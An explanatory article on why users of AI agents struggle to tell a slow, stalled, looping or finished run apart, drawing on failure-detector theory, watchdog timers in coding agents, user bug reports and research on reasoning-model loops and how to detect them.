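# Stalled or Still Reasoning: The Black Box Problem in User-Facing AI Systems

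## What can a user see while an AI system works?

The black box problem in user-facing AI systems is users' difficulty in telling what a system is doing between a request and its answer. Early chatbots replied within seconds, so the question seldom arose, but current systems can work for minutes or hours. In that time a system may be generating text, running a program, waiting for permission or repeating itself, or a lost connection may have ended the work. All of these can look the same on the screen. *Process opacity* means the user's inability to see what a running system is doing. It differs from the problem of explaining why a neural network produces one output and not another, which is the subject of most writing about AI "black boxes".

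A user of Kagi, a search company that also offers an AI assistant, described in a feature request how the screen showed a closed, motionless "Thinking" block while the assistant worked. The user could not tell whether the model was reasoning at length, stuck or timing out without repeatedly opening the block. The user suggested adding a small spinner that would turn only while the model was returning text. This would have shown whether text was still arriving, but not whether it was useful. The spinner would also have stopped during a web search, even if the search was working normally.

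### From request to answer

A request first goes to the provider's servers, where it may wait in a queue. In *Slow AI*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2025) argues that most providers are short of computing capacity and calls it "hostile" to hide the queue from waiting customers.

Once a machine is free, the model processes the prompt and begins to generate tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so the model cannot produce the end of an answer before the rest. Most chat products *stream* the answer, sending tokens to the screen as the model produces them, so the answer appears gradually. The delay before the first piece of text is the *time to first token*, during which the product has no output to display.

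A *reasoning model* takes longer to answer because it is trained to write out intermediate steps first. Users see this *reasoning trace* only if the product displays it, so whether the same model appears to be working can vary between products. Genkit's *Is it thinking or is it broken?*, a tutorial for a Google toolkit for building AI apps, shows how to display the trace. One setting turns the thoughts on, and a few lines of code sort the incoming pieces into "thought" and "text" and send both to the screen. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Deep Research API (deep-research-pro-preview-12-2025)*, a research agent's stream may carry only the final result unless the developer enables thinking summaries. Finzytrack's help page *Reasoning Models* describes a compromise in which the screen shows a climbing character count and roughly the first 500 characters of the trace.

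Many systems also make *tool calls*, which are requests by the model to run something outside itself, such as a search, a command or a file edit. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many such steps. The model generates a tool call, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then generates the next step. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer or a question for the user.

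*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) measured this cycle in a week of sampled traffic from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in June 2026. The data cover 13.5 million sessions, 3.2 million users and at least 27 models. The median model call took 5.3 seconds and the median tool call 166 milliseconds. One turn shown in the paper, from the user's message to the agent's final reply, had 36 model calls. Its timeline includes 9.1 seconds of model time, a 76-millisecond file read, 4 seconds of model time and a 28-millisecond build step. A user watching a list of tool names during such a turn would see each one appear briefly, with longer gaps while the model was generating.

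Some tool calls are much slower. Terminal commands averaged 68 seconds and builds 78 seconds, although a typical command or build finished in a few seconds or less. Agents also stop to summarise the conversation in a separate call when it nears the limit of what the model can take in at once. This happened in 7.8% of the Copilot sessions, and the median summary took about 22% of the turn's running time.

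Users can nearly always see the answer text. They can often see tool calls too, at least by name. In *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)*, Yocco praises the AI search engine Perplexity for listing its activities, including search terms, as it works. It is harder to see what a tool is doing once it has started. Queueing, prompt processing and summarising usually appear only as a pause.

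### Six states behind one indicator

Many products show an *activity indicator*, a spinner or pulsing cursor, during pauses. It shows that something is meant to be happening, but not what or how far along it is. Yocco, a user-experience researcher writing in May 2026, points out that designers took the spinner from older software, where a delay meant a slow network or a large file and the user could reasonably wait. An agent's spinner can appear in at least six different situations, and waiting is the right response in only two of them.

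| State | Right response | Cost of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning**: the model is generating intermediate steps | Leave it alone | Stopping throws away the work and the money already spent on it |
| **Running a slow tool**: a build, test or download is still going | Leave it alone, or check the tool directly | Stopping may leave files half changed |
| **Waiting for the user**: the agent needs a choice, a password or permission | Answer | The question goes unanswered and the task stands still, perhaps overnight |
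| **Looping**: text or actions continue but add nothing new | Stop it and change the instructions | Every repetition costs money |
| **Disconnected or crashed**: the work or the link to it has died | Reconnect, find out what survived, then resume | Waiting gains nothing, and resubmitting blindly can repeat an action such as a payment |
| **Finished but not displayed**: the answer exists and the screen has not caught up | Reload, or look in the history | Starting again means paying twice, and may overwrite a good result |

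A *stall* is any state in which the task will not advance without intervention. A crash usually causes a *silent stall*, in which the system produces no output. A *loop* is a stall in which the system keeps producing output. A system waiting for the user to answer a question is also stalled, but only until the user replies.

Agents routinely stop to ask such questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped itself in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Missing credentials or access accounted for 12%, and requests for approval for another 11%. By default, Claude Code also requires the user to approve each action. A user who has moved to another window will miss these questions and requests unless the product makes them conspicuous.

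Users find it harder to tell a slow tool from a failing one. Liu and colleagues found that, at the 95th percentile, failed terminal commands took 48 times as long as successful ones. A long wait is therefore some evidence of failure, but only to a user who can see that the agent is running a terminal command.

An AI system can show the same label when it is stuck in a loop as when it is reasoning. In the forum thread *Antigravity*, a user of Google's coding tool of that name saw a "thinking" indicator that never gave way to text. The reply suggested an infinite loop and advised a restart. But repetition does not prove that a system is stuck. About 9% of Copilot turns contained long runs of failures and retries, typically with 36 model calls, and the agents often still reached a solution.

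One state can also turn into another, as when a frozen tool sends an agent into a loop. A bug report on the issue tracker of Unity, a game engine maker, describes an editor that froze while its network connection stayed open. After each lost tool call, 600 seconds passed before a timeout (a limit on silence) expired. The model then retried, and the session repeated in ten-minute cycles "with the spinner never moving".

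An interface can also fail to show finished work. Another Kagi user saw a complete answer, then an error message. After the user refreshed the page, it returned to an earlier stage, where the assistant appeared to be still processing its sources, and stayed there.

More detail on the screen does not always help users tell whether a system is working. The thread *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental 01-21, incredibly long response time, currently 131000s* concerns a Google model from early 2025 whose timer had passed 36 hours. The model later answered in 42 seconds, and the user still did not know whether the long count had been a display bug or real computation. Status labels are also unhelpful when they stay the same whatever the job is doing. In the thread *Deep Research API (deep-research-pro-preview-12-2025)*, a developer reported jobs that stayed "in_progress" indefinitely. A respondent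 could not reproduce the fault but said that research time is capped at 60 minutes and that most complex tasks should take 20, so a job still labeled "in_progress" after two hours is almost certainly not researching.

### The older black box

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in machine learning: companies and states keep algorithms secret, most people lack the training to read code, and even experts with full access struggle to interpret large learned models. Process opacity overlaps with the first form, since a company may choose to hide a reasoning trace or a queue.

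Liu and colleagues worked from records of each step's time, duration, tool name and success or failure, and collected no prompts, source code or model outputs. The software around an agent can evidently log and display most of what a user would need to tell the six states apart, without anyone having to interpret a neural network. Looping is harder to detect, because deciding whether a long trace is making progress requires judging its content.

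Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, gave the name *gulf of evaluation* to the distance a user must cross to work out what state a system is in and whether that state meets their goals. Delay makes this harder because the user may forget what they intended or did. A set of university lecture slides, *Gulf of Execution and Evaluation*, illustrates a large gulf with an hourglass or spinning pinwheel shown while many files are being copied. Nielsen's *Ten Usability Heuristics* presents the remedy as a general rule, *visibility of system status*, under which users should always be able to tell what a system is doing from feedback that arrives soon enough to be useful.

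### How long tasks now run

Most waits are still short. In the Copilot data from June 2026, the median turn lasted 63 seconds, and about one in ten ran longer than 6.5 minutes. *Agent Metrics*, from the code editor maker Zed, gives similar figures for ten agents in 2026, with medians of 37 to 80 seconds and 90th percentiles of about 4 to 10.5 minutes.

The change is bigger among the longest runs. In Anthropic's data, the duration that only one Claude Code turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, using its own 2026 data on Claude Code, found that the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes a stress test in which OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-5.3-Codex, ran uninterrupted for about 25 hours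 and used about 13 million tokens.

These running times are easy to confuse with a better-known measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR, which rates tasks by how long they take a human. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the original plot, the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks. A five-hour task on this measure would take a person five hours, as Anthropic points out, but the model may finish it much sooner. Running times get longer as requests become more ambitious, though faster models shorten them.

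Misjudging whether a system has stalled can waste more time on a longer task. A user who wrongly gives up on a 40-second reply loses 40 seconds and tries again. Nielsen imagines a 29-hour experiment that fails in its final ten minutes because the agent lost its state. The causes he lists are ordinary: dropped networks, server reboots, and limits imposed by outside services. The people who must notice such failures are also changing. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported in June that non-developers were the fastest-growing group of Codex users. They are less likely than programmers to open a terminal and check whether a process is still running.

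Users already act on guesses about whether a system has stalled. In a sample of 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic found that 17% happened because the agent was "slow, hanging, or excessive", second only to the 32% in which the user supplied missing context or corrections. Users interrupt between 5% and 9% of turns, depending on experience, so about one turn in a hundred is interrupted for this reason. Claude itself classified the interruptions, and the category combines slow agents with hung ones, so the figures don't show how many of those users stopped a system that was still working.

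## Why does a silent system look the same as a slow one?

Whether an agent has hung or is just slow, the user sees a screen where nothing new has appeared for a while. Better design can remove some of this ambiguity, but part of it is logical. Computer scientists faced the same problem decades ago, when they began building systems from machines that could fail independently, and they worked out what one can infer when a machine sends no reply.

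### What silence can prove

A system is *asynchronous* if there is no upper limit on how long a step or a message may take. Suppose an observer in such a system has heard nothing from another process for ten minutes. That process may have crashed nine minutes ago, or it may be healthy and need eleven minutes to produce its next message. The observer has received the same messages in both cases, so no rule can tell them apart. Waiting another ten minutes doesn't help, because a healthy process might also need twenty-one.

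This difficulty lies behind one of the best-known theorems in computer science. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered a group of processes that must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1, much as databases must sometimes all record a transaction or all discard it. The theorem assumes that the network delivers every message exactly once and that the only possible fault is one process stopping without warning. Even so, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the group will reach a decision.

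The proof concerns situations in which both outcomes, 0 and 1, are still possible. It first shows that at least one starting situation is of this kind. If none were, there would be two starting situations that differ only in one process's input, one bound to end in 0 and the other in 1. If that process stays silent, the others must eventually decide without it, since it may be dead. But they cannot tell the two situations apart without its input, so they would reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.

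The second step shows that whenever the outcome is still open, the processes can handle the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and keep the outcome open. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives and no process crashes, yet the group never decides, so the possibility of a crash is enough to rule out a guarantee that the group will decide.

Fischer and colleagues assume that processes have no synchronized clocks, which rules out timeouts, and no way to detect that another process has died. They therefore cannot tell a dead process from a slow one. The theorem starts from this limitation and shows how it affects a group of processes that must agree. Fischer and colleagues also stress that such problems can be solved in practice, under more realistic assumptions about timing or with weaker guarantees.

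A user waiting for one agent is better off than these processes, because the user has a clock and often some idea of how long tasks take. Some products, such as Google's Deep Research, also cap how long a task may run. Without such a limit, a long silence can suggest a crash but cannot prove one.

### Missed crashes and false alarms

If we can't be certain whether a process has crashed, the next best thing is a suspicion with known properties. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg proposed adding a *failure detector* to the asynchronous model. This component keeps a list of processes it suspects of having crashed. It may be wrong, and it may later remove a process from the list.

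A failure detector can be judged on two properties, completeness and accuracy. *Completeness* means that the detector eventually and permanently suspects every process that crashes. *Accuracy* limits the mistakes it can make about processes that are still running, and in its strongest form requires that it never suspect a process before that process crashes. A detector needs both properties to be useful, since it could achieve completeness by permanently suspecting every process, or perfect accuracy by never suspecting any.

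Detectors usually rely on a timeout and *heartbeats*, small signals that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is alive. A longer timeout causes fewer false alarms about slow processes, but the observer takes longer to notice real crashes. If delays have no upper bound, no fixed timeout can rule out false alarms.

Chandra and Toueg describe a scheme that adjusts the timeout in response to mistakes. Each process regularly sends an "is-alive" message to the others. When a message fails to arrive in time, the receiver suspects the sender. If the message arrives later, the receiver withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the timeout for that sender, so the same delay won't cause another false suspicion. In a fully asynchronous system, delays could keep growing and the false suspicions would never end. In many real systems, delays eventually stop growing, and the timeout becomes long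 enough to cover them.

A failure detector can be unreliable and still be useful. Chandra and Toueg proved that processes can reach agreement using a detector that makes infinitely many mistakes, provided that a majority of processes survive, each crashed process is eventually suspected for good by some surviving process, and at least one surviving process is eventually no longer suspected. If the detector fails to meet either of the last two conditions, the processes may never decide, but they will not make conflicting decisions. A wrong suspicion can therefore delay the result but not make it wrong. AI agents often lack this protection, so a user who wrongly concludes that an agent has died and resubmits the task may end up with two payments.

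Chandra and Toueg also mention an older system, Isis. When it wrongly suspected that a process had crashed, it forced that process to crash, so to applications its detector never appeared to make a mistake. A user who kills a slow task is in much the same position, because nothing on the screen will show whether the task was already dead.

### How suspicious should a given silence make the user?

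The answer depends on how often runs stall and on how long healthy runs stay silent. Let *p* be the share of runs that stall, and *S(t)* the share of healthy runs that are silent for at least a time *t*. If a stalled run stays silent throughout, Bayes' rule gives

P(stalled | silent for *t*) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) *S(t)*).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 20 stall (*p* = 2%) and 980 are healthy. After ten seconds, half of the healthy runs are still silent. A silent run is therefore one of 490 healthy runs or 20 stalled ones, and has about a 4% chance of being stalled. After two minutes, only 1% of the healthy runs, or about 10, are still silent. The same 20 stalled runs are silent too, so the chance rises to about 67%.

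| Share of healthy runs still silent | Chance of a stall if 2% of runs stall | Chance of a stall if 0.2% of runs stall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 17% | 2% |
| 1% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 67% |

*All figures are invented for illustration.*

The last column shows why it is harder to tell from a silence whether a reliable system has stalled. If stalls are ten times rarer, a silence must also be about ten times rarer among healthy runs to justify the same suspicion.

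*S(t)* also depends on what the system is doing, since some tools, as in the GitHub Copilot data, can run far longer than a typical model call. Two minutes of silence might put a model call in the 1% row of the table and a large build in the 50% row. A user who sees only a spinner has to average over both, so naming the current step would change the user's estimate a great deal.

Heartbeats change the estimate even more. Suppose a healthy system sends a signal every ten seconds, the network loses 1% of the signals independently, and a crash stops the signals. One missed beat puts the chance of a crash at 67%, as before. A healthy system would lose two in a row only once in 10,000 times, so a second missed beat raises the chance to 99.5%. A third, after half a minute, raises it above 99.99%, however long the model normally takes to answer.

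Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts. For *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004), Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues sent heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan about ten times a second for a week. Of 5,845,712 heartbeats, 23,191 (0.4%) never arrived, and the losses came in just 814 bursts. By those counts, when one heartbeat was lost, the next was lost too about 96% of the time. The longest burst lasted about two minutes and included 1,093 heartbeats. Neither computer failed during the week, so it would have been wrong to take any of these silences for a crash.

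At one heartbeat every ten seconds, an outage of that length would block about eleven in a row. The number of missed heartbeats therefore matters less than whether the silence has lasted longer than the network's usual interruptions. In the invented example, if one healthy run in 1,000 is in the middle of such an outage, three missed heartbeats imply a 95% chance of a crash rather than 99.99%. The user still learns far more from them than from half a minute of silence in a system without heartbeats.

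### Suspicion by degrees

A timeout gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether a system has failed. Hayashibara and colleagues argued that a detector should instead report how suspicious the silence is and let whoever uses the report decide how to respond. They call this an *accrual* detector because the suspicion builds up as the silence continues.

Their version records the gaps between recent heartbeats and fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to them. From the curve it calculates the probability that a healthy process would be silent for as long as the current silence has lasted, and reports

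ϕ = −log₁₀(probability that the next heartbeat arrives even later).

If the observer suspects a crash when ϕ reaches 1, late heartbeats should contradict about 10% of its suspicions. The figure is 1% at ϕ = 2 and 0.1% at ϕ = 3. The probability in the formula corresponds to *S(t)* in the example above, so ϕ measures how unusual the silence would be for a healthy process. Calculating the chance of a crash also requires knowing how common crashes are.

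Because the curve comes from recent heartbeats, the scale adapts to the network. For example, if the gaps between heartbeats average 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, ϕ reaches 3 after about 16 seconds of silence. If the connection becomes erratic and the standard deviation rises to 6 seconds, ϕ takes about 29 seconds to reach 3.

A graded value also allows graded responses. Hayashibara and colleagues describe a master computer that hands out jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, the master stops giving a worker new jobs. At a moderate level, it cancels the worker's unfinished jobs and sends them to others. It removes the worker and releases its resources only at a high level. An AI product could similarly note that a step is taking unusually long, then offer to check the connection, and suggest a restart only much later.

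The exact probabilities are less reliable than the general idea. In the week-long test, single lost heartbeats kept causing false suspicions until the threshold was somewhere between 8 and 12, even though by the formula a threshold of 8 should produce only one mistake in 100 million. The bell curve is evidently a poor fit for a network that loses messages. Working software uses the method nonetheless. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, part of the documentation of a toolkit for building distributed programs, describes an implementation that sends a heartbeat every second by default.

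### When is it worth interrupting?

Even a well-founded suspicion doesn't settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *q* be the chance that the run has stalled. Let *L* be the time the user loses by stopping a healthy run, and *W* the time the user loses by leaving a stalled run alone until the next check. Stopping now has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L*, and waiting has an expected cost of *qW*. The user should therefore stop the run when

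*q* > *L* / (*L* + *W*).

Suppose stopping would throw away 20 minutes of work and the user plans to look again in 10 minutes. The threshold is 20/30, or 67%. In the table's 2% column, this means waiting until only about 1% of healthy runs would still be silent. If the system had saved its work and stopping would lose only one minute of it, the threshold would fall to 1/11, or 9%. The user could then act sooner, when about a fifth of healthy runs would still be silent. The rule leaves out money and the chance that the new run will also stall, so it is unreliable when *q* is only slightly higher than *p*.

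Saving partial work can thus help an impatient user as much as better detection does. What a product can save depends on the stage of the work. According to Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, a program can resume an interrupted response from the most recent block of text but cannot recover a partial thinking block or tool call. An interruption during a long stretch of reasoning is therefore especially wasteful, and if the reasoning is hidden, this is also when the user sees least.

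Claude Code used to discard partial output when a server error interrupted a response. The release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.199* describe a fix that keeps the partial text and adds a notice that the response is incomplete. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not automatically retry some stalls, including any that occur after the model has completed a block of text or a tool call but before it finishes the response. This is probably because a retry could repeat an action.

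Checking without interrupting the run is better still. Looking at a list of running processes takes a few seconds whether or not the run is healthy, and the result can change *q* much more than another few minutes of silence would.

### Pings and watchdogs in AI products

Current AI services already send a kind of heartbeat. When a program requests a streamed response from Claude, the server keeps the connection open and sends a series of labeled messages called *server-sent events*. Anthropic documents events for the start and end of the response, the start and end of each block within it, and each new piece of text. The stream can also include any number of "ping" events, which carry no content, and error events, such as when traffic is too high.

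Pings matter most when the server has nothing else to send. If a developer chooses to omit the model's thinking, the server opens a thinking block, sends only an empty piece of text and a signature, and closes the block. Tool calls can also cause pauses, because the models covered by the guide send each named value in a tool's input only once it is complete. A long value, such as the contents of a new file, may therefore arrive all at once after a gap.

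Some organizations route Claude Code through their own gateway, an intermediate server that passes requests on to the model provider. Anthropic warns them that pings may be the only data on the connection during a long thinking pause. If the gateway removes the pings or holds them back, a healthy response can look stalled. The same problem occurs when a gateway relies on a stream without pings, such as Amazon Bedrock's binary event stream, unless the gateway adds its own.

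Silence can also make a working request fail. Some networks drop connections that have been idle for a while, and Anthropic notes that the request may then fail or time out without any response. It recommends TCP keep-alive, a setting that makes the operating system send small probes over an idle connection. Anthropic's software library turns this setting on and also rejects non-streaming requests expected to take longer than ten minutes.

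The receiving program needs a *watchdog*, a timer that restarts whenever something arrives and triggers an action if it runs out. Without one, a program waiting for the next event will wait forever if the connection goes quiet without closing.

Changes to Claude Code's watchdog during 2026 show the trade-off. In March, the release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.84* gave its default threshold as 90 seconds. Anthropic's *Environment variables*, a reference page for Claude Code's settings, explains that before version 2.1.196, Anthropic's servers controlled whether the watchdog ran by default on direct connections, and it was off on other providers. Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026) announced that the watchdog was now on by default for all providers, and that it aborts and retries when a response stream produces no events for five minutes.

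Users can set a longer limit, but Claude Code silently raises any value under five minutes to five minutes. Anthropic says this allows for extended thinking and for proxies that hold data back. The approach resembles Chandra and Toueg's rule of lengthening the timeout after a false alarm, but here the developers made the adjustment for all users. As a result, if a connection dies during a model call that should take five seconds, the failure can go unnoticed for five minutes.

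Claude Code runs two timers to detect stalls. One tracks events, and the other tracks bytes of any kind, including pings. Before version 2.1.222, the byte timer did not run on gateway connections, and the event timer could report a stall there even while pings were arriving. Some connections also have a deadline for the first byte of a response.

Tools need watchdogs of their own. In June 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to abort a remote tool call with an error after five minutes without a response. Previously, it could wait indefinitely. Watchdogs can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic fixed a fault in which a message for one tool call could switch off the watchdog on another call running at the same time, leaving the second call unprotected without alerting the user.

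### Three misleading screens

One user of Claude Code 2.0.70 found that the first message of every session hung. The status line showed words such as "Simmering..." and "Pontificating..." and the clock kept running, sometimes for more than 15 minutes, with no error message. The only hint that no response was arriving was the token counter, which stayed at zero. When the user pressed Escape and tried again, Claude Code answered normally.

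The user traced the fault to a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. The computer's proxy setting was off, but the old address was still in the configuration. A networking tool called Clash read the address and sent Claude Code's traffic through a proxy that held back the streamed response. Everything that moved on the screen could therefore keep moving even if no response ever came. Five minutes at zero tokens should have raised far more suspicion than five minutes with a rising count, but the same cheerful status words appeared in both cases.

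The opposite mistake nearly happened in Gigacode, an interface that ran Claude Code through a compatibility layer. Just after the agent received permission to run a set of software tests, a session appeared to freeze, and no events arrived for about two and a half minutes. An investigation found that the test program had been running normally, using 14–18% of a processor, within a five-minute limit. The layer between the agent and the screen sent no events while a command was running, so events resumed only when the tests ended. Stopping the session after two minutes would have ended a healthy run about thirty seconds before it finished.

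In a third case, the work was already finished. *BUG REPORT*, a post by BoloJuju on OpenAI's developer forum, describes the Codex app showing "Thinking" for several hours, once overnight, while it ran no commands. After restarting the app, the user found the task complete and the model's reply waiting. The user reported that the app used about 700 tokens overnight. If that figure is right, it equals a few paragraphs of text, which would hardly take a model all night to generate, so the fault may have been in the display. But this is one user's account, and the person who replied in the thread asked for more details without identifying a cause.

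Anthropic has fixed a similar fault in Claude Code, where background jobs could show "working" indefinitely after the agent had ended its turn without producing output in the expected format. A timeout on the model's connection would not catch this, because the model has already finished sending. The program that displays the status has to check whether the task still exists.

### Alive, but getting nowhere

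A heartbeat is evidence only about the component that sends it. The operating system answers TCP keep-alive probes, so a frozen program's connection can still look healthy, as in the Unity bug. A ping from a model provider is better evidence because it shows that the provider's server and the route to it are working, but it doesn't show that the model has produced another token.

Developers can make the signal depend more directly on the agent's work. The person who investigated the Gigacode session suggested a regular status event showing the command's name and the time elapsed. The user would then have seen what was running, but the same updates might have continued after a test program locked up, until its time limit expired. Sending a signal only when the agent completes a step would be a stricter test of progress, but it would cause more false alarms during long steps.

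Even that signal would not show whether the completed step was useful. All the methods above detect silence, and the formula for the chance of a stall assumes that stalled runs are silent. A model that keeps repeating the same paragraph restarts the watchdog's timer with every word.

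## Can a system be busy and still be stuck?

A system can be busy and still be stuck. A language model can keep writing for as long as the surrounding software allows, whether or not the text brings it closer to an answer. A model stuck in a loop still produces output, so heartbeats and timeouts cannot detect the loop. A person or a program has to compare new output with old. This works to some extent for both reasoning traces and agents' actions, but it too produces false alarms.

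### Loops in a reasoning trace

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, with 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds involve high-precision arithmetic, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits. The other four involve long chains of dependent steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or logical paradoxes. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

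The models looped in two ways. In a *numerical loop*, a model repeats a cycle of digits. In a *statement loop*, it repeats sentences, often about trying the problem again. The table gives the share of LoopBench problems on which some models from 2025 looped.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
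| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.7% | 8.7% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

These rates come from problems chosen to cause trouble. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.1 looped on AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest, or on a sample of graduate-level questions. Statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. Qwen3-8B had them on 10.4% of LoopBench problems, compared with 1.7% for its base version, which had no reasoning training.

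A model can repeat itself without being stuck in a loop. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the digits 142857 forever, so a model that writes them again may be calculating correctly. LoopBench sets a limit of 500 digits, which makes it possible to tell a long calculation from an endless one. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting a trace as a persistent loop only if its wording keeps recurring and the model reaches the length limit without finishing. This avoids flagging a model that deliberately restates something and then finishes normally, but it can confirm a loop only after the run is over, which is too late to help a waiting user.

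### Why models repeat themselves

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied why open models loop. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. Many of the small models were "students", trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger "teacher". With the randomness of word choice turned off, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers to AIME problems, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A perfect imitator would have looped no more often than its teacher, so they concluded that errors in learning were a main cause.

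One such error makes a model favor easy steps over steps that make progress. Suppose that in each situation one of *n* hard steps is correct, and that the training examples show that step with probability 1 − *p* and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability *p*. A model that can't tell the situations apart will do best in training by giving the easy step probability *p* and each hard step only (1 − *p*)/*n*.

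Pipis and colleagues demonstrated the effect with small models trained to find a path through a graph. Five branches led away from a central point, and only one led to the goal. In the training examples, the path took the correct branch 70% of the time and went back to the start 30%. By the formula, a student that cannot identify the correct branch splits the 70% evenly among the five branches, so each gets 14%, while going back keeps its 30%. If the software always picks the most probable step, the student goes back every time, even though the paths in its training examples usually moved forward.

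A real trace showed a similar pattern. The student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, had to pair twelve letters into six words and find the probability that the last word contained G. It counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating how a word is formed until it was repeating one sentence. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the text from just before the final loop, it continued without getting stuck, so the problem was still solvable from that point.

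In another trace, the same student did move forward, but it made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Pipis and colleagues attribute such loops to errors that persist over time. A model that slightly favors the wrong option at one point tends to favor it again when a similar choice comes up.

Once repetition begins, it reinforces itself. Duan and colleagues found that models attended mostly to the beginning of the text and to the latest words. As copies filled the latest text, the next copy became more probable, until the model gave every word it produced a probability close to 1.

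Raising the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, makes loops less common because the model sometimes picks a less probable step. But it does not correct the underlying probabilities, and the students still wrote longer answers than their teacher at high temperatures. Numerical loops on LoopBench persisted even at a temperature of 1.

Studies disagree on whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues found that they did within the same model family, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looping 76% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter one 37%. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found fewer loops in larger models, but it defined a loop by the model's return to a line of reasoning it had already rejected. Duan and colleagues found no significant link with size, and their Qwen3 models looped on about 30% of problems at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Harder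 problems also caused more loops in most of the models that Pipis and colleagues tested, so a better model may still loop, but on harder questions.

### Can software catch a loop before it starts?

A trace can start to repeat in meaning before it repeats in wording. Duan and colleagues showed this using *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the hidden states for each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups of similar ones. In a statement loop from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the trace began cycling through the same few groups while each sentence was still worded differently. Sentences such as "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try" often preceded a loop.

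In two models, simple classifiers could tell hidden states inside a loop from normal ones with more than 99% accuracy, but by then the repetition is already visible in the text. To get an early warning, the researchers applied a classifier to each new sentence and combined its scores using *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), a standard method for detecting a shift in a series of measurements.

CUSUM keeps a running total *S*. After each sentence *i*, the classifier gives a score *x*, which is higher when the hidden state looks more like a loop. The method subtracts *r*, the average score in normal runs, and adds the difference to the total, which can't fall below zero:

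*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*).

One odd sentence raises the total briefly before ordinary sentences bring it down again, while a lasting shift makes it climb. The alarm sounds once the total has stayed above a threshold *h* for a set number of sentences in a row. In this invented example, *h* is 5 and the set number is three.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
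| Score minus normal average | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Running total *S* | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 |

The high score at sentence 2 comes to nothing. The total passes 5 at sentence 7, and the alarm sounds at sentence 9.

Across eight open models, this method caught 64–76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal runs. Dropping the requirement that the total stay high increased detection to 72–86% of loops and false alarms to 40–62% of normal runs.

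Duan and colleagues describe the false alarm rate as low, but it would be a serious problem in a product. Their test used roughly equal numbers of looping and normal runs. If only 50 of 1,000 runs looped, the method would catch about 37 of them and raise about 276 false alarms at the study's average rates, so only 12% of its warnings would be right. A warning might therefore justify checking the run more closely, but not stopping it. Only whoever runs the model can read its hidden states, so users of a closed model would depend on the provider to apply the method.

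### When an agent repeats an action

Agents' loops are easier to detect because each tool call leaves a record. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and returns the same result. The repeated call adds no information. In one example from the paper, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and received the position 3,0, but instead of marking that server as visited, it kept running the same search and getting 3,0 again.

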